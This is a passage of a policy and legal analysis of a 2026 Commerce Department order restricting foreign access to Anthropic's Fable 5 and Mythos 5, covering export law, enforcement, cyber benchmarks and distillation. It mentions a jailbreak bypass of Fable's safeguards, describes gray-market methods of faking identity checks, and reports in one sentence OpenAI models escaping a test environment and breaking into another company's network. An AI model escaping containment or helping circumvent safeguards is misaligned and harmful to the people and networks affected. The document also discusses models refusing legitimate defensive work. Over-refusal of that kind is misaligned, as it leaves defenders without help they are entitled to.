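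BIS likes these letters because they are quick. Rozenshtein explains that they avoid the delay of publishing a draft rule and taking comments. Kessler told Congress that they also don't need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a license application does, according to S&P Global. The letters are also private, which helps when a public rule would warn smugglers which route the government has noticed. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that BIS has described them as one way it tells companies about diversion risks, and that it sent some to Nvidia in 2025 about products bound for China.

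According to Just Security, such letters usually concern specific counterparties, and public restrictions on them often follow. The letter to Anthropic named no counterparty. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that it covered sending either model out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States.

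Commerce plainly thought those verbs covered answering a prompt, though none of them obviously does. On 26 June it lifted the requirement on Mythos 5 for selected institutions "and their foreign national employees", in a letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Those employees would only be using the hosted model, so they needed an exemption only if Commerce regarded that use as an export.

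### The rule on military intelligence

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. One is § 744.22(b) of the EAR. BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* lets the bureau require a license for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers" when it sees an unacceptable risk of a military-intelligence end use or end user in certain countries. These are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, plus two further groups that include Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria.

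The power covers any item "subject to the EAR". BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* applies that phrase to nearly every commodity, piece of software or technology in the United States, whether or not it is on the control list. Commerce therefore didn't need a list entry for AI models to use § 744.22.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence end uses the models would enable. The regulation defines an end use narrowly, as developing, producing, operating or maintaining weapons and other listed military items in support of a military intelligence service. But it also covers end users, meaning the services themselves, and that definition is much easier to meet. Russia's GRU would be an end user if it ran Mythos 5 to look for security flaws in a power company's software, even if no listed weapon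 was involved. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported offensive capabilities give the finding of risk some factual basis in the public record.

A bigger problem is that BIS wrote the rule for a short list of adversary countries, and Lutnick applied it to every foreign person. Mayer Brown calls this use of the rule "without precedent".

Commerce's best answer is probably the risk of diversion. The rule allows BIS to restrict exports to harmless destinations when an item might end up with a listed intelligence service, and a GRU officer can open an account in a few minutes by posing as a Canadian graphic designer. BIS can name the chip distributors it distrusts, but it has no way to name the suspect users of a hosted model when there are hundreds of millions of users and the provider doesn't check their nationality.

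That argument justifies restricting more than a list of countries, but it doesn't explain why Commerce's letter restricted foreigners and not Americans, since the same officer could just as easily pretend to be an American. It also leaves the word "specific" with almost no meaning, because every export of the models to any foreigner would qualify.

The rule's licensing policy also suits only its original purpose. BIS reviews applications under § 744.22 with a presumption of denial, which makes sense for a sale that may reach Chinese or Russian spies. But the same presumption would have applied to an application from Anthropic to serve a hospital in Toronto. The applicant must also set out everything it knows about the military-intelligence end use, and the hospital would have had no such use.

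### Interim controls on emerging technology

The letter's other legal ground is 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It looks like a better match because the text, as reproduced by FindLaw, isn't limited to named countries or to spies, and it expressly lets Commerce impose interim controls by notifying a single company that it needs a license.

But the controls apply only to technology that the government has already identified through a regular process involving several departments. Congress required the departments to consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. The process must also include public notice and comment. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so Commerce would have to point to an earlier identification of a broader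 class of technology that includes Fable, or argue that it can impose interim controls first.

The statute fits together better if agencies first identify a technology and interim controls then cover the months it takes to write detailed regulations. The second argument has some force, because a power to act in the interim is not much use if the slow identification process has to finish first. If identification must come first, Kessler may be right that "is informed" letters in general need no interagency review but wrong about a letter that relies on § 4817. The letter from Rep. Liccardo's office asked Lutnick about this issue, although it cited the paragraph on levels of control, not the one that requires notice and comment.

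The paragraph on levels of control requires Commerce to consider the lists of restricted countries and the likely end uses and users when it decides how strict to be. Commerce must at least require licenses for countries under a US embargo. Congress seems to have expected controls to differ by country. The section doesn't forbid a worldwide license requirement, but it's hard to see how an official who had considered those lists would choose the same control for Canada and North Korea.

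Commerce could act at once under § 744.22, but only against a risk from certain countries. It could act worldwide under § 4817, but only after a process that takes months. It isn't clear that citing both in one letter would let it act worldwide at once. Both provisions also cover only exports, reexports (from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. If use of a hosted model is none of these, neither provision covers it.

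### Export, release and deemed export

Whether a foreigner in the United States receives a deemed export by using a hosted model depends largely on what counts as a "release". Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone exchanges technology or source code with a foreign person in speech or writing. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, the machine-readable form in which programs usually run.

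The statute defines "technology" more narrowly than everyday speech does, as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item. A manual for making a controlled machine part would qualify.

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might have been trying to control: the weights, the dangerous content a model can produce, and any use of the running model. The legal answer differs for each.

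### The weights

An Indian engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's San Francisco office might open the files containing Fable 5's weights to make the model run on fewer chips. If weights are technology, Anthropic has then made a deemed export to India, and if she sends the files to a colleague in Bangalore, it has also made an ordinary export. According to Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release, and Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export law.

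A January 2011 BIS advisory opinion on foreign staff doesn't settle whether this engineer needs a license. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud computing* (2013), BIS found that cloud companies don't need deemed-export licenses for foreign administrators who maintain their systems, even if customers have stored controlled technology there. The opinion concerned customers' files, and Export Compliance Training Institute's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* says access to other controlled technology could still require a license. That could include Fable's weights, which belong to Anthropic rather than to a customer.

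Anthropic would have two arguments left. First, it could argue that weights resemble object code, which it could share freely with the engineer, because nobody can read them like a blueprint. But BIS classified weights as technology in its January 2025 diffusion rule, under ECCN 4E091, where the "E" marks technology and a "D" would have marked software. Second, Anthropic could argue that an engineer who has permission to open the files but never does hasn't received a release. BIS accepted this in 2016, as the next example shows. Neither argument would protect the engineers who work on the weights every day.

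### Any use of the running model

When a designer in Lyon asks Fable 5 to correct a spreadsheet formula, her prompt travels to a server and an answer comes back, but the model doesn't move. BIS has considered arrangements like this several times and each time declined to call them exports.

In reply to a company's question about cloud computing, BIS (2009) said that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider isn't sending the user any commodity, software or technology. It added that such a provider doesn't have to ask about its customers' nationality, but in 2026 Anthropic had to shut down two models because it hadn't asked its customers for that information.

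BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to finished programs. A foreign user, even a foreign government, who runs an application on a US server without downloading it has received no export of software. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) states that the EAR "do not control services as such", with two exceptions. Mayer Brown notes that the industry relies widely on the advisory opinions and that BIS still has them on its website.

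The government still has a case. Critics attacked the cloud opinions long before Fable existed. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that someone abroad who uses Photoshop on an American server uses it exactly as someone who has installed it at home does. If the purpose of the law is to keep a capability away from Russian intelligence, the location of the file hardly matters. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export attorney Dilyn Loveless also argues that export law has always covered intangible technology and software, and that it exists to govern capabilities with both civilian and military uses, such as frontier models.

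The 2009 opinion also concerned a different kind of service, in which customers ran their own programs and the provider couldn't see what they were doing. Anthropic supplies the model that composes the answer, which makes it more like a consultant than a landlord renting out computers. BIS warned in the opinion that different facts might lead to different obligations.

These are good reasons for BIS to reconsider its position, but much weaker reasons to think the position had already changed by 12 June. Companies had organized their services around that position for more than a decade, and an agency reversing such a policy would normally have to announce and explain the change.

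If the person with the spreadsheet is a French student in Columbus, Ohio, nothing has been sent abroad, so Commerce can rely only on the deemed-export rule, which requires a release. BIS wrote in the 2016 rule that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because such access doesn't reveal anything. The student sees an answer about her spreadsheet, but not the model's weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review concludes that if this isn't a release, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreign nationals' access inside the United States.

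The exclusion of object code also strengthens her case. An American company could give the student a working copy of an ordinary program to run on her own laptop without making a deemed export, as long as it gave her only the object code. It would be strange to treat letting her send questions to a program she never receives as a more serious transfer.

Commerce might argue that access amounts to a slow release of the model, because a rival can use distillation, training on enough of the model's answers to copy part of what makes it valuable. Harvard Law Review answers that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, but that possibility doesn't make object code a release under the regulations. The reply seems right for the student who asks one question. It is less convincing for an organized group that sends millions of prompts to copy the model, because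 extraction is then the purpose and not just a possibility. But a rule based on that concern would cover bulk harvesting, not ordinary use.

### The exception for published software

Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could also argue that Fable 5 is not subject to the EAR, because the EAR does not cover published software and Anthropic had made the model available to the general public.

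The publication defense looks weak. Under the 2016 definition, software is published when it has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Anthropic's customers can't disseminate Fable because they never have a copy. Mythos 5, which went only to selected partners, is even further from the definition. The defense would also be awkward to combine with Anthropic's best argument, because Anthropic could only claim to have published the software by letting people use it if it accepted that use is a way of receiving the software, which Commerce needs to prove.

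The exception fits open-weight models far better than hosted ones. The odd result is that export law might cover a model that the developer keeps on its own servers and can switch off, but not an equally capable model that anyone can download.

### Dangerous outputs

Commerce could avoid much of this trouble by controlling what the model writes. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers may themselves be technology, if they contain information necessary to develop or use items that the EAR cover, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks. It would then be clear that something had moved. If Fable sends working attack instructions to Lyon, they have left the country, and giving them to the student in Ohio is a written exchange with a foreign person. Attack scripts may also count as source code, which the deemed-export rule explicitly covers.

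BIS left room for this theory in 2014, when it ruled out an export of software but wrote in the same sentence that "there may be export of technology in this context". The 2009 opinion is less helpful, because BIS decided there that the user who takes home the results of a computation, not the provider, is responsible for exporting them. But those users had supplied the program and the data, whereas a user who types one line and receives a page of attack code has supplied very little of that code.

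The theory fits only a small part of what Fable does. The regulations don't cover information that isn't technology in the legal sense, such as the answer about the spreadsheet, or published information, such as an explanation of a flaw copied from a public catalogue. Commerce would also have to identify which controlled items the dangerous answers help to develop or use. Mayer Brown and Harvard Law Review both note that the letter named none, and it imposed its requirement on the models, not on any kind of answer.

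To justify banning all foreign access because some answers are dangerous, Commerce would have to argue that nobody could reliably separate those answers from the rest. Rozenshtein calls this a preventive justification that depends on whether Anthropic's filters work. As Loveless puts it, "you stop the deemed export first and adjudicate the technical merits later". That might be a reasonable emergency measure against a jailbreak that opened up everything Mythos can do, but it's hard to justify for the bypass Amazon found, with its simple test code and an exploit that Haiku could also write. Harvard Law Review raises the legal objection that answers nobody has yet requested are only potential access, which BIS had already said is not a release.

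The three people and the three possible objects of control come out as follows.

| | Weights | Dangerous outputs | Any use of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Indian engineer in San Francisco who opens the weights** | Probably a release, and so a deemed export | Deemed export if she receives controlled technology or source code | Using the model adds nothing to her access to the weights |
| **Designer in Lyon who sends a prompt** | No export, since the weights stay put | Export if the answer contains controlled technology or source code | No export under the cloud opinions, though Commerce could argue for changing them |
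| **French student in Ohio who sends a prompt** | No release | Deemed export if the answer contains controlled technology or source code | No release, and the weakest case for Commerce |

Anything the table lists as an "export" or "deemed export" still needs a license only if some rule requires one. The letter nevertheless covered the whole right-hand column, where its legal support is weakest.

### Powers Commerce did not use

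**ECCN 4E091**, the diffusion rule's entry for model weights, was still in the regulations in June, though unenforced. Reviving it would have given Commerce a published definition of what it was controlling. This would have helped with the engineer but not with customers, whose use the rule did not restrict. Commerce would also have had to enforce a Biden-era rule that the administration had denounced as a burden on American innovation.

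BIS can temporarily list an item in a holding category, 0Y521, while it decides on a permanent classification. Mayer Brown proposes doing this for models once the government has worked out which technical features concern it. Every developer could then see the same threshold. But listing an item doesn't change what counts as exporting it, so the problem of the designer in Lyon would remain.

**Controls on the activities of Americans.** One of the two exceptions for services in the 2016 rule is § 744.6, which restricts what "U.S. persons" may do for certain foreign weapons programs even when they export nothing. BIS confirmed in 2009 that cloud providers are subject to it if they know their service will directly assist such a program. *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (BIS, 2021) added activities connected with military intelligence, and § 744.6 has its own "is informed"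 provision. If Commerce feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use the models, § 744.6 looks like a more natural power than the one it chose, since that section doesn't depend on calling a service an export. It wouldn't have supported a ban on the student in Ohio. An order requiring Anthropic to keep out particular intelligence services, and anyone it had reason to think was acting for them, would have been much narrower and much easier to defend.

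The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs most US sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), can restrict services directly. Its Russia sanctions already cover certain cloud-based services. BIS warned cloud companies as early as 2009 that they might need OFAC's permission to serve some customers even if they didn't need a BIS license.

Sanctions suit a government that can name the countries or people it wants to exclude, but not one that wants to ban all foreigners. Executive Order 13873, an existing emergency order on information technology, deals mainly with imports and particular foreign adversaries, according to Harvard Law Review. OFAC also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

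The Berman Amendment further limits IEEPA by barring the president from using it to restrict "informational materials". Congress wanted to keep sanctions from restricting the exchange of ideas. A model's written answers arguably count as informational materials, but the model itself is harder to classify. Harvard Law Review presents the amendment as a limit on sanctions that the export regulations lack, which is true of § 744.22. But Congress wrote the same exemptions into § 4817, under which Commerce may not control any technology they describe. Commerce therefore still faces the question of whether the exemptions apply, even though it didn't use sanctions. A customer, Legion LegalTech, has raised that question in a lawsuit against the order.

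### Remote access in Congress and at BIS

The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to items subject to the EAR, a power it lacks. Members of Congress were already trying to give BIS that power before anyone outside Anthropic had used Fable 5. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending in Congress at the end of June.

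Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both treat the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't cover remote access. The bill is weak evidence of this, because one chamber's vote in 2026 can't settle what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power that already exists. The bureau's published opinions are better evidence because they record how the agency in charge understood its rules at the time.

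If the act became law, it would remove the main objection to applying the order to the designer in Lyon. Commerce would still have to connect her to military intelligence under § 744.22 or complete the identification process under § 4817. The act would give BIS power over a kind of transaction, but it would not specify which models are dangerous enough to restrict.

In November BIS took a different approach to remote access. Since 2023 exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the company receives them elsewhere, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. But a Chinese company could rent time on the same chips in somebody else's data center, so BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule to stop companies from getting around the restrictions this way.

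The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips when the supplier knows they will go into a data center that provides a significant amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have a parent company headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold for a significant amount is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines chip speed and number, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100s. Linked data centers count together.

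BIS treats the shipment of the chip as the export and the remote customer's use of it as the dangerous end use that makes a license necessary, so it didn't have to decide that renting a chip is an export. Part 744 has always worked this way. The approach fits less well for data centers that already have their chips and their Chinese customers. They must get a license within 90 days to continue the service or "face future export restrictions". In these cases BIS comes close to licensing the service itself, though it still relies on the threat of withholding hardware.

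The same method wouldn't work well for Fable 5. A Chinese developer that rents a thousand chips to train its own model is a large, identifiable customer, and the data center needs more American chips every year. The designer in Lyon uses a tiny fraction of a chip that may never leave the United States, so there may be no shipment to which BIS could attach a condition about her.

The November rule also differs from the June order in procedure. BIS published it with a numerical threshold that applies to everyone and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The rule shows that BIS can write a general rule on remote access under its present powers when it starts from an item that someone ships.

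In the same rule, BIS formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including ECCN 4E091. BIS now has a published control on renting chips to Chinese companies, but no list entry for frontier model weights and no published rule on using such a model. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". For a hosted model, the tool he has shown them is another private letter, which relies on the same disputed meaning of "export".

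## Carrying out a nationality ban and measuring what it stops

Anthropic obeyed the June order by switching both models off, which took a few hours. To obey it as written and keep Fable 5 running for Americans, the company would have had to find every route to the model, establish the status of the person using each one, cut off some of its own staff and keep records to prove it had done so. A future order might allow weeks instead of an evening, but the job would still be hard, and most of the failures would be ones that a determined adversary could use to gain access.

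### Finding every route to the model

Anthropic's own app is the easiest route to close because each user has an account. Many other people use a model through a product such as a sales platform or code editor, which sends their requests through the API under one company account, so Anthropic can't see which employee is using it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises businesses to look for these API connections in internal tools, customer-facing systems and autonomous agents (programs that carry out long tasks without a person approving each step).

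An AI agent has no nationality. Suppose a German contractor reports a fault to an Ohio manufacturer, and the manufacturer's agent sends the report to Fable 5 for a repair. Someone would have to decide whether the contractor counts as having used Fable, and the fault-tracking software would have to pass on his nationality with the report, though such software rarely has a field for it.

Programs also don't always specify a model by name. They may use an alias for the newest version, or switch to a second model when the first is busy, so an engineer who searches the code for "Fable" can miss a connection to it. Greenberg Traurig suggests checking aliases, routing rules and fallback behavior in test systems as well as live ones. Anthropic may not know who the customers of cloud companies and other resellers are, so it would have to trust each reseller's checks or stop supplying that reseller.

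### Establishing who is foreign

The letter covered any "foreign person", a term that in export law excludes lawful permanent residents. A French engineer with a green card could keep using Fable 5, while her French colleague on a work visa could not. Anthropic would need proof of citizenship and, for noncitizens, proof of immigration status.

The information a provider already has doesn't show a user's nationality. An internet address shows roughly where a connection comes from, unless the user hides it with a virtual private network, but even a correct location doesn't reveal citizenship. A payment card shows which bank issued it, but foreign students in the United States can have American cards, Americans living abroad can have foreign ones, and one corporate card may pay for staff of many nationalities.

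A provider that wants to do better has to ask for documents, and an industry already gets around such requests. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a gray market that sells American models to customers in China, where the providers prohibit their use. Sellers register accounts in bulk, supply foreign phone numbers and accept local payment. They forge identity documents, and if a provider insists on a live check, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to pass it. Customers pay as much as 70 to 90 percent below the official price. An intelligence service might hesitate to use these sellers, since some of them sell records of what their customers ask, but it could copy their methods.

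Suppose 100 million people use a model, 40 million of them are Americans (counting permanent residents), and a check gets each person's status wrong 1% of the time.

| | Check lets them in | Check shuts them out |
|---|---|---|
| **40 million Americans** | 39.6 million | 400,000, wrongly |
| **60 million foreigners** | 600,000, wrongly | 59.4 million |

On Commerce's reading of the law, the provider would be making unlicensed exports to 600,000 people, under a letter that threatened criminal penalties. If each of the 400,000 Americans locked out complained, reviewing the complaints at ten minutes each would take about 67,000 hours, more than a year's work for thirty people. A stricter check would catch more foreigners but also lock out more Americans.

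The 1% is also an average over people who mostly aren't trying to fool the check. The check would stop most ordinary foreign users, such as a graphic designer in Toronto, but a GRU officer who buys an account that a real American has verified will get in nearly every time.

### Foreign staff and records

Anthropic would also have had to cut off its own foreign employees' access to the models. It could have done so without firing them, contrary to a CEPA commentary's claim that firing them was the only way to comply, although an engineer hired to work on Fable would have little to do without access.

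Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of the labs' own engineers. But the legal test doesn't count citizens or permanent residents as foreign nationals, and many of those engineers will have become one or the other. The share locked out is therefore smaller than the foreign-born share, though the figure can't show by how much.

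Finally, Greenberg Traurig recommends that companies keep records of when they suspended access and which model they used instead. Companies can't always switch to Claude Opus 4.8 immediately. For example, a bank that has validated a different model for a task, or promised its clients to handle their data in a certain way, may have to review the replacement first.

When Commerce allowed selected institutions to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, it included their foreign employees, so it didn't need to separate users by nationality. It had to judge only the institutions, which already knew their staff. This works for a hundred organizations that a government can check one by one, but not for a consumer product.

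### What an adversary lost

A ban denies an adversary only what the adversary can't get elsewhere. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that Fable 5 could write proofs of concept, code showing that someone could exploit a flaw. He said only Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, could turn these into fully autonomous attacks. An adversary who wanted proofs of concept had plenty of substitutes for Fable 5, as Anthropic found when it gave Amazon's problems to other models. It is less clear whether other models could also produce autonomous attacks.

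UK AISI tests models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. At the end of April, the institute reported that GPT-5.5 had completed all the steps in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10 (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). No earlier model had done so. Krikorian cited the scores as a sign that the capability was no longer confined to one company's model.

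Mythos Preview's one extra success in ten runs is almost no evidence about which model is better. Two models that each had a true success rate of 25% would still get different scores in about four out of five such comparisons. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 runs, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10, which gives a range of about 7% to 65%. The models could be equally good, or one could be several times better than the other.

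About two weeks later, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first simulation in 6 of 10 runs and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time by chance, so this result isn't decisive either. But the newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 runs.

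CAISI's tests separate the two models better because they draw on more tasks. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and scores how powerful an attack the model can build from each. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41% and Opus 4.8 38%, with a standard error of about one point. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on a set of hacking puzzles, but Mythos Preview had a real lead in building attacks, which is what the government was worried about.

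The testers had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models, so a foreign attacker with an ordinary OpenAI account would have got less help from GPT-5.5 than these scores suggest. They also tested Mythos Preview, while the order covered its stronger successor, Mythos 5. For both reasons, the comparison probably understates what the order withheld from someone who would otherwise have obtained Mythos 5. It is much less informative about Fable 5 with its safeguards working.

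### The Chinese models anyone can download

An adversary who doesn't want to depend on an American company can download a model instead. Around the week of the ban, the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai published the weights of new models, Kimi K2.7-Code and GLM-5.2 respectively. Graylin and Rosenwasser date Z.ai's release to 13 June, the day after the order, and call it a response. CAISI dates it to 16 June. On either date, Z.ai must have trained the model well before Lutnick wrote his letter, so only the timing of the release and its marketing, which promised access without borders, can have been a response.

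Krikorian called these models comparable but said they didn't prove parity with Mythos. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as good at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February, and well behind Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that required building an exploit. Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can remove its safeguards anyway.

In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* similarly estimated that the best open-weight models performed like closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The open-weight models were also cheaper, with a full-length run of the network simulation costing about $46 on GLM-5.2 and $85 on Opus 4.6. But the closed models in this comparison came out before the big jump in April, and the institute warned that the 4-to-7-month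 gap doesn't predict when an open-weight model will match Mythos Preview.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, partly closed the gap. CAISI (2026) tested it jointly with UK AISI and last updated the results on 12 August. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 runs, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. It did much worse at building exploits and never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

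| Model | Availability | ExploitBench score | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos Preview** | Vetted partners | 57% | 6 of 10 runs (newer version) |
| **GPT-5.5** | Public, with safeguards | 41% | 3 of 10 runs |
| **Kimi K3** | Hosted; weights due by 27 July | 32% | 1 of 10 runs; step 17 on average |
| **GLM-5.2** | Open weights | 21% in July, 24% in August | Step 11 on average |

The simulated network has no defenders and sets off no alarms, so a model that gets through it might still fail against a well-run bank. Small organizations with weak defenses are at greater risk. By August, a downloadable model could replace Mythos for part of an attack on such a network, but not for the hardest part.

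### What delay could buy

The best argument for a restriction rests on those gaps. Krikorian, who opposed the order, conceded that an export control can provide "friction and time". If attackers will get Mythos-level tools within months anyway, a government may reasonably want to use those months to repair the most dangerous flaws.

A policy of delay only works if defenders keep the model while attackers don't. UK AISI describes the gap as a window for defenders who have access to the most capable closed systems. The order took Mythos 5 from both sides between 12 and 26 June, which made the defenders' lead less useful during that time. The partial return of access on 26 June made more sense as a policy of delay than the original order did.

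Friction also discourages casual attackers. Someone who would type a jailbreak into an app on a whim may not bother to buy a gray-market account or rent the hardware to run GLM-5.2. Such people probably far outnumber intelligence officers, and some of them do real damage. But the benefit is hard to measure, because the same person could have switched to GPT-5.5 on the evening of 12 June.

### Distillation and the September advisory

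The strongest evidence for the government's side came later, on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of distillation, or training their models on the answers of American ones. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the agencies' estimate as billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) over millions of exchanges since late 2024. The companies allegedly pooled fraudulent accounts, bought access through resellers that hide where a request comes from, and automatically removed identifying data. When a provider blocked one route, the traffic switched to another, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

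The agencies say that Moonshot took data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was available for only three days before the June order led to its shutdown. It came back on 1 July, and Kimi K3 came out on 16 July. If the agencies are right, Moonshot must have collected the data in those three days or after Commerce withdrew the controls. Three days would have been enough to start, since the agencies also say that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. So the order may have interrupted the copying, and a longer one would have prevented more of it.

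Uren thinks the controls probably would have stopped distillation, but only because they stopped everyone from using the models. If Anthropic had managed to follow the letter's actual terms and keep Fable 5 running for Americans, the order would have done less against it. Distillers would have needed accounts that looked American, and they were already buying foreign phone numbers and borrowed faces. Anthropic had accused Alibaba of using more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

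China's Commerce Ministry called the September accusations groundless and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies, according to KLKN-TV's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. The ministry also said that distillation is common practice, including in the United States. In July, when American officials first accused Moonshot over Kimi K3, the ministry had also denied that Chinese companies distill American models but said that companies in both countries use the technique widely, according to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

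The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, and the agencies agree. Developers routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. The agencies object to bulk extraction through false accounts in breach of the providers' terms. Their case about Beijing's role is weaker. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", a much weaker claim than state direction, and SecureWorld notes that they presented no direct evidence of state coordination.

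Reuters provides evidence that doesn't depend on the agencies. Its reporters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had used the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models to train defense systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). A later review of more than 300 documents found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American outputs to train Chinese rivals (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). These findings partly support Lutnick's worry about military users. But a distiller can learn a lot from a model's answers to ordinary questions, so fixing a jailbreak wouldn't have helped much.

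By September the agencies were recommending that providers look for suspicious behavior, such as a new account that immediately reaches its usage limit or a group of accounts that act in coordination. A provider can do this without knowing anyone's nationality.

### What defenders lost

Over the weekend after the order, Stamos organized an open letter to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. It had just over 40 signatures on Sunday evening and nearly 150 by Tuesday, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signers included Sophos' chief executive, Joe Levy, the computer scientist Paul Vixie and security executives at Adobe and Zoom. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", and that other models, including Chinese ones, could do what had alarmed the White House.

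Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026) reports that industry and academics instead wanted the government to consult them, make AI policy through a democratic rule-making process, enforce it openly with time for companies to fix problems, and restrict no more than safety requires.

Krikorian gives figures for what such models can do. In a single release, the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. By late May Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had patched 97 of them. These figures come from Mythos Preview, which the order didn't name, so they show what defenders gain from this kind of model, not what they lost in June. Finding bugs also probably wasn't the main obstacle. About 1,500 reported flaws were still waiting for a patch, so two weeks without new reports would have done those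 projects little harm, though a company using Mythos 5 to write the patches would have lost more.

The letter's signers also weakened their own case by joking that Fable 5's protections were so aggressive that security people had laughed at them on launch day. If Fable wouldn't do most security work, security teams can't have lost much when it was withdrawn, especially as Opus 4.8, the model that answered its blocked cyber requests, stayed online. They could still miss Fable for ordinary programming. The serious loss was Mythos 5, which only a small group of partners had. But the signers' claim that no "real risk" justified the order is hard to accept for Mythos, given what Stamos himself said it could do.

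Their worry about the precedent is more persuasive. Stamos said the government had established that American models can't do defensive security research. If a developer can lose a product because it helps someone test a patch, it is safer to make the next model refuse, and those refusals will hamper defenders long after the order ends. Only a month earlier, House members had written to Cairncross asking him to expand controlled access to these tools for trusted defenders (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

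A case from July shows the harm a model can do by refusing too much. OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network. Five senators wrote in an August letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) that the company turned to a Chinese model to investigate because American ones kept refusing to help. The June order didn't cause those refusals, since Commerce had already withdrawn it, but it gave every developer a reason to build models that refuse too much.

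### Customers and allies

Customers lost access briefly but without warning. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products during its three days on sale had to replace it overnight, though there can't have been many of them. A similar order against a model that hospitals and banks had used for a year would do far more harm. The senators expect customers to prepare for such an order by keeping American models out of critical work or by choosing Chinese ones.

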